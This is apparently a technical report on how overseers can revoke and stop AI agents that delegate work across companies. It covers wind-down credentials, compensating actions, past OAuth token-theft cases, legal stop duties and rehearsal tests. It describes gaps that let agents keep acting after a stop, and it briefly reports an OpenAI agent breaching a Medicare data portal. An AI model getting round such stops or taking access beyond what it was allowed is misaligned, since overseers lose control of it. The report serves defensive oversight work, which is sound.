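Suppose one of C's suppliers accepts reservations but offers no way to look one up, block it or learn its outcome, and the reservations have no reliable expiry time. After noon, the supplier might do nothing more, or it might turn the reservation into an order at 12:20. C's records at noon are identical in both cases, so a verifier that depends on them can't tell the cases apart, just as it can't when the evidence ends at stage C3.

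Zhu and Wang conclude that the only sound answer for such a supplier is "undetermined", however long A waits. The supplier could change this by offering a reliable status query, a block, a final receipt or an expiry time it enforces. Before the work starts, A could require C to use only suppliers that offer one of these, or set a low spending limit for the others.

The procedure has the same weakness for any unlisted system. If C forgets to list a second supplier connection, the verifier may report "stopped" while orders continue through it. Every company also has to adopt the procedure and operate its blocks honestly, and a long network failure can keep the result at "undetermined" indefinitely.

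Zhu and Wang tested their software on 17 prepared cases, and all gave the expected outcome. The late effect went through in two cases with only a cancellation, and in one where A's record existed but the receiving system had no block. In the two matching cases with a block, the receiving system refused it. These results show that the software follows its specification on a small suite. The tests ran without any outside provider, so they don't show that real suppliers or agent platforms could provide the evidence the procedure needs.

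Santos-Grueiro's method can establish that work at one provider has passed the point where it could cause a forbidden effect. The method described here can use that result as one company's statement and add the messages between companies. A buyer who can't get all three companies to adopt the full procedure can still apply its test by asking, for each queued message, job and reservation, whether anyone can show that it has ended.

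### Leaving a purchase half finished

A stop that is too abrupt can instead leave a purchase across three companies half finished. Such a purchase lacks the protection of a single database, where a transaction normally either completes or leaves no trace. By noon, C's agent has reserved the bearings and may have paid a deposit on the housings, but it has not arranged delivery for either.

Revocation can also prevent agents from cleaning up. To release the bearings, B's agent has to send an instruction to C's agent. But if C revoked the token of B's agent at 12:00:06, C will refuse that instruction, just as it refuses new orders. Because nobody released the reservation, the supplier turns it into an order at 12:20, which is the purchase the stop was supposed to prevent.

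Database researchers addressed a similar problem with sagas, which are long transactions divided into smaller steps, each with a compensating action that counteracts it. Zhu and Wang note that the application performs compensation explicitly and that revocation doesn't trigger it automatically. Someone therefore has to define the compensating actions and authorise a program or person to carry them out.

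| What happened before noon | Compensating action | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| 11:50: C's agent reserved 400 bearings | Release the reservation before 12:20 | Possibly a fee |
| 11:55: C's agent paid a €300 deposit on housings | Ask the supplier for a refund | Whatever part of the deposit the supplier keeps |
| 11:58: A's order system accepted an order | Cancel it before 12:30 | A record of the cancelled order |
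| 11:59: B's agent sent the parts list to a delivery company | Ask the company to delete it | The company's staff may have read it |

Compensation rarely restores the original situation exactly, and it doesn't make an unauthorised order authorised. In Santos-Grueiro's model, a forbidden effect remains a violation even if somebody reverses it later. A's report on the stop should therefore list an order placed after noon even if C cancelled it two minutes later.

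The companies should also make each action safe to repeat. If C asks for the €300 refund and the connection fails before the reply arrives, C won't know whether the supplier received the request. If C retries with the same reference number, the supplier can recognise the repeat and avoid paying twice.

### A credential that can only clean up

A can avoid disabling the clean-up by arranging for a narrow wind-down credential, which replaces the revoked one and permits only the compensating actions. For the bearings, C's authorization server might issue this token to B's agent at 12:00:06, when it revokes the ordinary one:

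```json
{
  "iss": "company-c-login",
  "sub": "company-b",
  "act": { "sub": "agent-b" },
  "aud": "company-c-ordering",
  "iat": 1796644806,
  "exp": 1796646000,
  "jti": "unwind-01",
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "reservation",
    "actions": ["read", "release"],
    "task": "parts-dec-07-unwind",
    "reservations": ["R-1150"]
  }]
}
```

B's agent can use the clean-up token only to look up and release reservation R-1150. It can't create or change a reservation, since permission to change an order for 400 bearings could also be used to raise it to 4,000. The token expires at 12:20, when there is nothing left to release. C should tie the token to the agent's key and issue no refresh token with it. The clean-up task has its own name, so blocking "parts-dec-07" doesn't stop it, and an overseer can revoke it separately.

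The clean-up credential has to come from a new decision. If C left the old token working for another 20 minutes, B's agent could use the time to place more orders. A new grant also keeps the records simple, because the verifier can report that the manager's original approval has ended while the clean-up continues under different authority.

With the wind-down credential, the stop might go like this:

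1. At 12:00:00, A's order system refuses new orders for the parts purchase and holds the one from 11:58.
2. At 12:00:01, A's agent asks B to cancel the task. A sends its revocation notice two seconds later.
3. At 12:00:06, C revokes the ordinary token of B's agent and issues the wind-down token.
4. At 12:00:10, B's agent asks C to release the bearings. C does so through its own supplier account and returns the supplier's confirmation.
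5. At 12:10, if no confirmation has arrived, the software alerts a person at C, who has ten minutes to phone the supplier.

A's own staff can cancel the 11:58 order without another company's agent. A, B and C have to agree on the other compensating actions in advance, including who pays any fees, because nobody can reliably work out a list of them in the first minute of a stop.

Some evidence suggests that agents will use a separate permission properly. In one test in Santos-Grueiro's study of commit-time authorization, agents fixed a software bug and tried to publish the result, but their permission to publish to the live system had been silently revoked. In 11 of 12 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Claude models, the agent then published to a test system, which the instructions had named as an alternative and for which it had a separate permission. In the approval tests, agents that had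 to find a permitted way forward after a change succeeded less often, in 30 of 42 cases for GPT-5.6 Sol and nine of 42 for Qwen.

None of these tests required an agent to undo its own work. A should therefore put the exact clean-up steps in the agent's instructions. A better option is to give the wind-down credential to an ordinary program that carries out a fixed list of steps, since releasing reservation R-1150 doesn't require a language model.

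Who does the cleanup matters most when the overseer suspects the agent itself. If the only problem is a wrong parts list, A has no reason to distrust B's agent, so that agent can reasonably clean up. If an attacker has taken control of the agent, even permission to cancel is dangerous, because the attacker could cancel orders that a factory needs. C should then issue the wind-down credential to a separate program or a member of staff, and check the list of reservations against its own records, because the compromised agent may have written the list.

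## What past mass revocations stopped and what they missed

Most of the evidence so far comes from specifications and tests, but since August 2025 several companies have also had to revoke large numbers of OAuth tokens at short notice because attackers had stolen them and were using them to copy customers' data. In the three best-documented cases, customers had given another company's application access to their records, much as Company A gives B's agent access to its parts list. Most of the stolen data was in Salesforce, a cloud service that companies use to store customer, sales and support records.

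### Drift, August 2025

Drift is an AI chat agent, sold by Salesloft, that businesses put on their websites to talk to visitors. Many businesses connected it to Salesforce, so Drift's systems held tokens that gave access to their Salesforce data. According to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, attackers got into Salesloft's code repositories between March and June 2025 and later took the tokens from Drift's cloud systems. The Hacker News' *Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI* (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected.

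*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) dates the misuse of Salesforce data from 8 August to at least 18 August. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. In its first notice, Salesloft said it had detected the problem that same day.

Cloudflare (2025), which runs internet infrastructure and used Drift on its website, published a detailed timeline of what happened to its data.

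| Date and time (UTC) | What happened at Cloudflare |
|---|---|
| 12 August, 22:14 | The attackers log in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account with a stolen credential |
| 13 to 16 August | They study the account, copy some records and count the support cases |
| 17 August, 11:11:56 to 11:15:18 | They copy the text of the support cases |
| 20 August | Salesloft revokes the tokens and publishes a notice, but Cloudflare doesn't know that it is affected |
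| 23 August | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare |
| 25 August | Cloudflare disables Drift's user account and revokes its client ID and secrets |
| 2 September | Cloudflare notifies its own affected customers |

The main export took three minutes and 22 seconds and finished three days before the revocation on 20 August, so revoking the tokens a few hours earlier would not have helped Cloudflare. If somebody had noticed the first login within a day or two, revocation could have prevented most of the theft, because the attackers spent four and a half days preparing the export.

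The revocation stopped the attackers from using the same tokens again, but it may not have interrupted any ongoing misuse, since the last known misuse was two days earlier.

Customers could also cut Drift off themselves. When Workday, which sells business software, learned of the problem on 23 August, it disconnected the app and invalidated Drift's tokens. But a customer can do this only once it knows there is a problem, and the early notices were vague. According to PagerDuty's *Salesloft Drift Data Breach* (2025), Salesloft told PagerDuty of a "security issue" on 20 August and of an attack three days later.

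### What the Drift revocation didn't cover

The revocation on 20 August covered Drift's connections to Salesforce, but Drift also had tokens for other services. On 9 August, the attackers had used its email tokens to read messages in a few Google Workspace accounts. Salesloft at first wrongly told customers who didn't use the Salesforce connection that they weren't affected. Larsen and colleagues reported on 28 August that Google had revoked the email tokens.

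Some customers had connected Drift to other services with API keys instead of OAuth. Salesloft couldn't revoke those keys centrally, so on 27 August it advised customers to revoke each one at the service that had issued it.

The stolen data also contained credentials. Larsen and colleagues concluded that the attackers were mainly looking for passwords and keys that would open other systems. Cloudflare searched its stolen support cases and found 104 of its own API tokens, which customers had pasted into messages. It replaced them all and found no sign of suspicious use. Revoking Drift's access did not disable these tokens, and nobody could have listed them in advance because they were in the text of messages, not in any record of Drift's permissions.

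Salesloft may also have restored access too early. In its revocation notice, it asked administrators to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, which would give Drift new tokens. Mandiant, the security firm that investigated, later dated the intrusion from 22 March to 5 September. Customers who reconnected in August may therefore have put new tokens into a system the attackers could still reach, though Salesloft reported no sign of continuing misuse.

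According to Salesforce's *Security Advisories*, Salesforce closed that route on 27 August by disabling the Drift connection, and disabled all other Salesloft integrations a day later. Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September and brought it back on 16 September. An overseer who revokes an agent's tokens should likewise block new ones until someone has found out what went wrong.

### Gainsight, November 2025

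Gainsight sells software for managing customer relationships, and its application connects to Salesforce. On 19 November 2025, Salesforce noticed requests that used Gainsight's tokens but didn't come from Gainsight's network. It revoked all active tokens for the connection that day and removed the application from its app store.

According to Parameswaran, Gainsight's chief technology officer, the attackers tested about 250 tokens on 22 October to find out which still worked, then used the working ones to call Salesforce from 16 to 19 November. The misuse continued until the day of the revocation, so the revocation probably cut it short. Gainsight's *Supporting Our Customers and Community* (2025) put the number of customers known to have lost data at "a handful". This can't be compared directly with the 700 in the Drift case, which counts organisations that were potentially affected.

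The 285 tokens Mandiant examined dated from October 2017 to August 2023. If every connection had expired after a year, none of these tokens would have worked in October 2025, even though nobody knew about the theft. Customers had already helped by routinely replacing tokens over the years, so only about 23% of the set, or some 66 tokens, still existed in Gainsight's systems by late November.

Mandiant never found where the tokens had leaked from. Gainsight's logs went back one year, and the leak was at least two years old. Salesforce could revoke the tokens without knowing the source, which is an advantage of revocation. But because the source was unknown, Gainsight couldn't rule out that other credentials had leaked the same way, so it had to treat them as suspect.

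Dealing with those took much longer. Krempges (2025), in *Salesforce Security Advisory FAQs*, a running series of updates from Gainsight, describes the steps:

- HubSpot, Zendesk and Gong, three other services that Gainsight connects to, each paused their own connections and decided separately when to restore them.
- Google disabled Gainsight's OAuth clients, so customers who logged in to Gainsight with a Google account were locked out.
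- On 4 December, Gainsight cut off connections to Amazon's storage service for customers who hadn't replaced their keys since before 2025.
- Customers had until 13 February 2026 to replace keys for many other services, 86 days after Salesforce revoked its tokens.

The revocation also stopped a lot of legitimate work. Salesforce disconnected every Gainsight customer, including the large majority with no known data loss, and didn't approve reconnection until 10 December, three weeks later. HubSpot and Gong approved it about a week after that. An overseer who halts an agent this way will probably face pressure to reconnect it before anyone has established the cause.

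Some of that pressure was visible in January, when customers found that Salesforce was ending each connection 30 days after they authorised it, even if they used it every day. Gainsight objected that its connector already replaced its refresh tokens automatically, and after discussions with Salesforce the limit was gone by the end of the month. A regularly used connection can again last until somebody revokes it.

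### Klue and Context.ai, 2026

Klue sells software that helps sales staff keep track of rival products. Salesforce Ben's *Another OAuth Hack* describes it as an AI platform for competitive intelligence. On 11 June 2026, attackers added code to Klue's systems that collected its customers' OAuth tokens. The earliest activity was at 12:56 UTC, according to Datadog Security Labs' *Detecting the Klue supply chain attack in Salesforce instances* (2026).

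Salesforce alerted Klue the next day. Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026) reports that Klue shut down the affected servers and replaced its OAuth credentials that morning. Datadog Security Labs' timeline differs slightly, with Klue removing access to Salesforce on 12 June but revoking the credentials for all customers on 13 June.

Despite this speed, the attackers stole data. Help Net Security's *Klue breach lead to Salesforce data theft, Huntress affected* (2026) reports that they took business contacts, price quotes and sales messages from Huntress, a security company that used Klue, but no passwords or payment card details. Datadog Security Labs found that the attackers had used refresh tokens to keep access to some customers' accounts.

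The stolen tokens also covered services other than Salesforce. The *Cybersecurity Alert* from FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, lists HubSpot, SharePoint, Zoom, Gong, Chorus, Clari, Google Drive and Slack. Klue held the credentials for every connection, so it could act on all of them, whereas Salesforce could block only the connection to its own service. Salesforce did so on 17 June, five days after alerting Klue, according to its *Security Advisory* (2026).

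Klue was slower to tell customers what had happened than to cut off the attackers. Its general alert on 13 June didn't identify the affected customers. On 16 June, some staff at Huntress received an extortion email giving the company 48 hours to respond. Klue notified Autodesk, a design software company, the same day.

According to Huntress, the attackers first got in with a credential Klue had created for an abandoned prototype and never revoked. A routine revocation when the prototype ended would have prevented that entry.

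In another case, attackers used Google Workspace OAuth tokens from the AI company Context.ai to get into the internal systems of Vercel, which hosts websites and applications. Trend Micro reports that they exposed settings from some customers' projects. Such settings often include passwords and keys, which each customer has to replace. The intrusion at Context.ai began in about February 2026, and Vercel disclosed the attack on 19 April. Without the date the tokens were revoked, we can't tell how much of those two months was spent noticing the attack and how much was spent revoking the tokens.

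### Noticing usually took longer than revoking

The other cases can be divided the same way. In the table, the time to notice starts when the tokens were first known to be misused, not when they were stolen.

| Case | First known misuse | Detection | Revocation | Notice to customers | Time to notice | Time from noticing to revoking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift, Salesforce data | 8 August 2025 | 20 August | 20 August | 20 August, with details from 23 August | 12 days | Same day |
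| Drift, Google email | 9 August 2025 | Confirmed 28 August | Reported 28 August | From 28 August | Up to 19 days | Probably the same day |
| Gainsight | 16 November 2025 | 19 November | 19 November | By the following week | 3 days, or 28 from the test of the tokens | Same day |
| Klue | 11 June 2026 | 12 June | 12 June, or 13 June for all customers | 13 June, with some details from 16 June | About 1 day | Same day or the next |

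For Drift and Gainsight, noticing the misuse clearly took much longer than revoking the credentials. For Klue, the two delays may have been about equal. Cutting the time to revoke from a few hours to a few seconds would have helped much less than noticing the misuse a week earlier.

Detection was slow partly because the attackers used tokens Salesforce had properly issued, through connections that customers had approved. Microsoft's *Defending SaaS-based applications against ShinyHunters OAuth abuse* (2026) found that the activity often looked like an application's normal work and didn't produce the unusual logins that security software looks for. The network address was a better clue, and it revealed the attackers at Gainsight. Salesloft later told its partners to treat any Drift request from outside a known list of addresses as suspicious. Salesforce could have refused such requests automatically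 if customers had restricted each token to the vendor's own addresses.

"Same day" is also a coarse measurement. A company that took 12 hours to revoke a token could still appear as "same day" in the last column, and an agent making 20 calls a minute could make 14,400 calls in that time. The dates also don't show when every server began to refuse the tokens. Once an overseer knows that an agent must stop, as the manager does at noon, the delay in noticing is over and the rest of the window matters most.

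### How far the comparison holds for agents

People committed these thefts, and the applications themselves hadn't gone wrong. The cases therefore look better in some ways and worse in others than a stop aimed at an agent.

A faulty agent may be harder to detect than a thief. C's ordering agent would use its own token and key from its usual network address, so a check that catches a thief would not flag it. The overseer would have to notice that the orders themselves were wrong. But an overseer who watches what an agent does may see a wrong order within minutes, whereas a customer may never notice that someone has copied their data.

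For most of the intrusion, the attackers at Cloudflare left gaps of a day or two between visits, which gave the defenders a chance to stop them that they didn't take. An agent could log in, study the data and export it in one continuous run, so an overseer would need to detect the problem and revoke access much faster.

Salesforce's part of the job was unusually easy because it ran both the service that issued the tokens and the service that held the data, as A does for its own order system. It could therefore cut off hundreds of companies without asking each one. In a chain where A, B and C each issue their own tokens, no single company could revoke them all. The credentials outside Salesforce are more like that chain, and they took from eight days to almost three months longer to deal with.

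None of the attackers had to get around a revocation in the middle of a task, though some were collecting passwords that would have let them try. The cases therefore can't show how often an agent would switch to another account to finish a purchase.

The sample is small, and the cases aren't independent. Microsoft found overlapping methods across the attacks on Drift, Gainsight and Klue. Much of the evidence also comes from companies' accounts of their own responses, which they have an interest in presenting as quick. The cases are good evidence that one platform can withdraw many tokens within a day of deciding to, but they can't show how often a revocation across several companies would succeed.

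### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government didn't learn of it until September, Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident unacceptable.

It isn't clear whether the agent held a delegated credential for the portal. If it didn't, an overseer had nothing to revoke. Only OpenAI could have stopped the agent at its source, though the portal's operator could have blocked the access if it had found it. If the agent did hold a credential, the issuer could have withdrawn it, but the government would still have learned of a reason to do so about three months late.

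## Agreeing who may order the stop, and the legal duty to be able to halt AI

The Australian government had good reason to stop the agent at the Medicare portal, but OpenAI controlled the agent. Similarly, the purchasing manager is the overseer in the parts purchase, but other people hold most of the controls. The table shows who can revoke each credential, assuming that C's agent runs on a hosting platform that vouches for its identity.

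| Credential | Manager | A's administrator | B | C | Hosting platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens for A's order system and parts list | Only if A lets users withdraw consent | Yes | Only its own agent's | Only its own agent's | No |
| Token that A's agent uses at B | No | By asking B | Yes | No | No |
| Token that B's agent uses at C | No | No | By asking C | Yes | No |
| B's keys for price databases | No | No | Yes | No | No |
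| C's supplier accounts | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Identity of C's agent | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The manager may not control any of the six.

The split delays the stop even within A. If the manager needs 20 minutes to find an administrator, an agent making 20 calls a minute makes 400 more calls, which is worse than waiting for a 15-minute token to expire. A can avoid this by giving the manager a control that revokes the authority for one purchase and keeping an administrator on call for broader revocations.

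The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes how PwC Singapore divides these roles for three agents that draft parts of internal reports. The "use case owner" must ensure that human oversight is in place, a technical team builds and monitors the system, and a risk team advises on access rights. The case study doesn't name anyone who may halt the agents. A should name someone with that authority, and a deputy, for each purchase.

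### Terms to agree before the agents start

A may have no contract with C, so B has to accept A's terms and impose the same ones on C. The figures below assume that A can tolerate about 40 unwanted calls.

| Term | What A could ask for | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum token life | Two minutes for tokens used in ordering, with no refresh tokens | It limits the window if a revocation notice never arrives |
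| No authority that outlasts its parent | A derived token expires no later than the token it came from | Otherwise each extra company adds two minutes |
| Subscription to revocation events | B subscribes to A's events and C to B's, with a daily test message | A can't subscribe on their behalf during an emergency |
| Time limit for enforcement | All gateways refuse calls within 30 seconds of A's notice | A company can receive a notice without acting on it |
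| Receipts | Each gateway confirms its refusal within 60 seconds of A's notice | A can see which gateway has failed |
| Disclosure of further agents | B names each company it engages, and that company's access points, before giving it work | A can't check access points it doesn't know about |
| Contact for manual stops | Somebody with the power to revoke answers the phone whenever the agents are working | A phone call still works when the notices fail |
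| Rehearsals | Monthly, and after any change to a gateway | A broken connection may otherwise go unnoticed until a real stop |

B may not want to name C, because A could hire C directly next time. As a compromise, B could list C's access points under code names and relay any manual stop to C. A would then depend on B's staff to reach C.

IMDA advises companies to settle each party's obligations in their contracts and to consider terms on security, performance and data protection. It also suggests asking outside providers for a separate identity token for each agent and a log of its tool calls. IMDA doesn't mention revocation in this advice, but A could include the terms above under security.

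If a provider can't offer enough control, IMDA suggests choosing another provider or giving the agent less to do. The pharmaceutical company MSD, another of IMDA's case studies, confines the agents in outside vendors' software to those vendors' own systems by default. Similarly, A could let B's agent search for parts but not order them.

A contract alone can't stop an agent. If C ignores a revocation, A may have a claim against B, but the parts will still arrive. A should enforce the terms in software where it can, as with the rule that B gets no assertions without a working subscription.

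### Rehearsing the stop

The most detailed official security advice on agents is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US wrote together. It tells organisations to develop and test procedures for detecting, containing and recovering from a compromised agent, but doesn't set out a test. For the parts purchase, a rehearsal could go like this:

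1. The companies set up a dummy purchase with its own authority. Test agents send harmless price enquiries through every access point, several times a minute.
2. The same agents also work on a dummy order for office chairs, which should continue throughout.
3. C reserves a test item with a supplier that has agreed to take part.
4. The manager orders the stop at a time that B and C don't know in advance. The test agents keep trying for 15 minutes.
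5. The companies repeat the test with one of C's gateways cut off from revocation notices. A phones C's contact to have that gateway blocked by hand.

| What A measures | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Time from the manager's order to the first refusal at A's order system | 10 seconds or less | Longer |
| Receipts from the gateways at B and C, in the normal run | All within 60 seconds | Any late or missing |
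| Last call accepted, in the normal run | Within 30 seconds of A's notice | Any later call |
| Last call accepted by the cut-off gateway | Within two minutes of A's notice | Any later call |
| A's report on the run with the cut-off gateway | "Partial" or "violated" | "Complete" |
| Work on the office chairs | No calls refused because of the stop | Any such refusal |
| Test reservation | Released before it becomes an order | Becomes an order |
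| C's contact | Blocks the gateway within ten minutes of A's call | Takes longer or doesn't answer |

If the cut-off gateway accepts a call after two minutes, some token has lasted longer than the companies agreed. If a company fails the test, A should suspend ordering through it until it passes a repeat test.

A few successful rehearsals are weak evidence that a stop is reliable. A stop that fails one time in four would pass ten independent rehearsals about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056). A could automate the parts that don't need people and run them every night, leaving the phone call for the monthly test. The automated runs would still miss faults that appear only under heavy load or when an agent looks for another route.

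### The "stop" button in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act will legally require some companies to make their high-risk AI systems stoppable. Under paragraph 4(e) of the Act's human oversight rules, set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people assigned to oversee a system must be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that lets the system halt "in a safe state".

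The article mainly addresses the provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed. The provider must supply a system that the deployer, the company using it, can oversee. The provider can build in oversight measures, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The overseer's abilities must be "appropriate and proportionate", so the same stop may not suit every system.

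The EU has postponed the duty. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, a law firm's guide, gives the new dates for the part of the Act that contains Article 14:

- **2 December 2027** for systems that are high-risk because of their use, as listed in Annex III of the Act.
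- **2 August 2028** for systems that are high-risk under the product safety laws listed in Annex I.

*Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, the official FAQ from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms the first date and the postponement to 2027 or 2028.

Buying parts is probably not a high-risk use, but selecting job applicants can be. Suppose A's agent asks B's agent to find candidates for a job, and B's agent engages C's agent to score them. C's agent reads applications from A's recruitment system and enters its scores there. A's overseer finds that the scores are unfair and revokes the access C's agent has to the system.

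There is a good argument that this satisfies paragraph 4(e). The phrase "similar procedure" leaves room for something other than ending a process. The article's purpose is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the unfair scores can't affect anyone further if A's system refuses them. A deployer can also carry out the revocation, which the article allows.

The argument against is that the wording requires the system itself to halt, and C's agent would still be running after the revocation. If it had copied the applications, it could go on scoring them and send rejection emails from C's own account. The revocation might also leave A's recruitment system in an unsafe state. If C's agent had scored only half the candidates, A's software might treat the missing scores as zeros and reject the other half.

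The answer depends largely on what counts as "the system". If it includes all three agents, A's overseer needs a way to halt C's agent too, and revoking A's tokens may not be enough. If C's agent is a separate high-risk system, C's overseer needs a way to stop it, while A's overseer needs one only for A's system. Each company might then comply even though no single person could halt the whole recruitment process. Article 14 doesn't mention agents that delegate to one another, so it doesn't settle which reading is right.

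Revocation is probably enough if every decision about a candidate has to pass through A's system and A has a safe way to handle unfinished applications. If C's agent can affect candidates by other means, A should also get C to provide a stop that A's overseer can trigger and that covers at least the agent's work for A.

### What official guidance recommends

The joint guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate published has the most to say about withdrawing an agent's authority. CISA (2026), one of the two US agencies involved, announced it on 1 May. Its recommendations include:

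- replacing permanent secrets with credentials that expire when the job is done
- revoking any extra rights as soon as the subtask that needed them has finished
- forbidding agents to start unapproved delegations without an expiry time and a record of who granted what
- automatically restricting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly
- checking identity and authority for every request at a central decision point

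One of the guidance's scenarios resembles the parts purchase. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the agent's permissions only at deployment. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses, then uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because the agent was allowed to do both. Narrower permissions would have limited the damage even before anybody noticed the attack.

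The recommendations mostly suit a single organisation. A can run a central decision point for its own systems, but B and C will have their own, and the guidance doesn't explain how one company should pass a revocation to the others. It does advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out many company purchases.

IMDA's framework, updated in June 2026, recommends limiting an agent's authority to a set time or a single session and making it non-transferable by default. It also advises companies to track agents centrally, remove identities they no longer need and prepare ways to take a faulty agent offline. The parts purchase can follow the non-transferable default if A's login service issues B's agent its own token, because A then approves and records each delegation. Tokens that an agent can narrow and pass on without asking A don't fit that default. IMDA acknowledges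 that current identity systems have difficulty with agents that create other agents.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from its cybersecurity centre, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how companies should revoke agents' keys and handle delegation on behalf of a user. They name SCIM, a standard for managing accounts across systems, as a possible way to revoke agents' identities. SCIM could remove an agent's account at several services, but it doesn't itself control whether a service accepts a token.

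The project focuses on agents inside a company, where the company can see and control more. Booth and colleagues exclude external agents from untrusted sources from the initial work. If A does not count as trusting B and C, the resulting advice may not cover their agents.

*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the draft received more than 600 formal responses. The centre has since published a summary of the comments and is still collecting more, according to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the US government's current term for AI.) The centre plans to produce a practical guide with worked examples.

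NIST's *Back to the Future*, a related post by two of the draft's writers, recommends separate identities for agents and credentials that last only as long as a short-lived agent needs them. It points to several of the standards A could use, including DPoP and Cross App Access, but doesn't discuss how to revoke a credential early.

Companies have asked NIST to go further. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises responses to a separate NIST enquiry about securing agents, and lists Okta, Twilio, Cloudflare and the OpenID Foundation among those calling for measures such as verifiable identities, narrow permissions and "machine-speed revocation". Some of these organisations sell or develop identity technology, so they have an interest in how NIST responds.

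### False and malicious stops

A fast-acting stop can quickly cause damage if it is triggered maliciously or by mistake. An attacker who stole A's signing key could cancel its purchases and leave a factory without parts. An attacker might also trick an agent into behaving strangely so that an automatic rule cuts it off. An honest overseer can also mistake a large but legitimate order for a fault.

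Signed notices prevent anyone without a signing key from forging a stop, and a stolen key does less harm if B lets A revoke only authority that came from A. OAuth's standard revocation request is similarly limited to the client's own tokens. Phone requests can be faked too, so C's contact should call back on a number agreed in advance before blocking anything.

Requiring two people to approve every stop would prevent some mistaken stops but delay justified ones. A could let one person stop a single purchase and require two for a stop that affects the whole company. Restoring access should also take two people, because it is usually less urgent. No agent should be able to restore its own access, and the Australian Signals Directorate likewise advises against letting agents change their own privileges.

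Whether to pause first and investigate afterwards depends on the costs. Suppose it takes ten minutes to check an alarm, a faulty agent loses €1,000 a minute, and a needless ten-minute pause costs €500. If *p* is the probability that the alarm is genuine, pausing immediately is cheaper on average when:

*p* × €10,000 > (1 − *p*) × €500

This holds when *p* is above about 5%, so A should pause even if the alarm is probably false. If pausing would halt a production line and cost €20,000, *p* would have to be above about 67%. In that case, A should look for a cheaper way to limit the loss while it investigates.

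### When one customer's stop affects another

C's ordering agent also works for Company D. If A could make C shut the agent down, A's mistake about a parts list could halt D's deliveries. If D were A's competitor, A would also have a reason to abuse the power.

The contract should therefore follow the rule in *VERA* and let A stop only work that no other customer's authority covers. C can make this practical by using separate grants and, where possible, separate copies of the agent for each customer.

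If C can't separate the work, or if the agent itself is compromised, C may have to stop the agent for everyone, as Salesforce did when it disconnected all of Gainsight's customers. C should make that decision because it can see which other customers depend on the agent. C's contract with D should allow this suspension and require C to notify D promptly, so that D can arrange its deliveries another way.

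### Restricting an agent without stopping it completely

A full stop may be excessive when the problem is small. Bhakti Pitre, a vice president at the software company ServiceNow, argues that a kill switch is "not just a button" (Anthony, 2026, *ServiceNow says AI agent kill switches need business context*). Pitre says a company might only need to pause and investigate an agent that has stopped producing results, but should "pull the plug" if an attacker tricks an agent allowed to offer 10% discounts into offering 100%. ServiceNow sells software for controlling agents, so it benefits if customers want more than a simple off switch.

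Official guidance also supports graded responses. IMDA suggests scheduling a review for minor alerts, temporarily halting the agent for serious ones, and considering termination and a fallback system for a catastrophic fault. For the parts purchase, the steps could be:

| Measure | When to use it | Who may order it |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the spending limit, or require approval for every order | Prices look unusual | The manager |
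| Suspend ordering but allow price searches | The parts list may be wrong | The manager |
| Revoke all authority for this purchase | The parts list is wrong | The manager |
| Revoke everything that A has granted to the agent | Somebody may have stolen the agent's key or taken control of it | A's administrator, or the manager if the administrator can't be reached |

The main weakness of this approach is that B and C must be able to enforce each step. If C's gateway can only allow or block an agent, an instruction to suspend ordering but permit searches may have no effect. The companies should agree that if a gateway can't apply a partial restriction, it will block the purchase completely.

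Restricting an agent also leaves it with some access, so a compromised agent that can only read prices and parts lists can still copy them. An overseer who tries each step in turn may also give the agent several extra minutes to act. If A has reason to suspect the agent itself, A should begin with the full revocation and restore access gradually as the investigation clears the agent.
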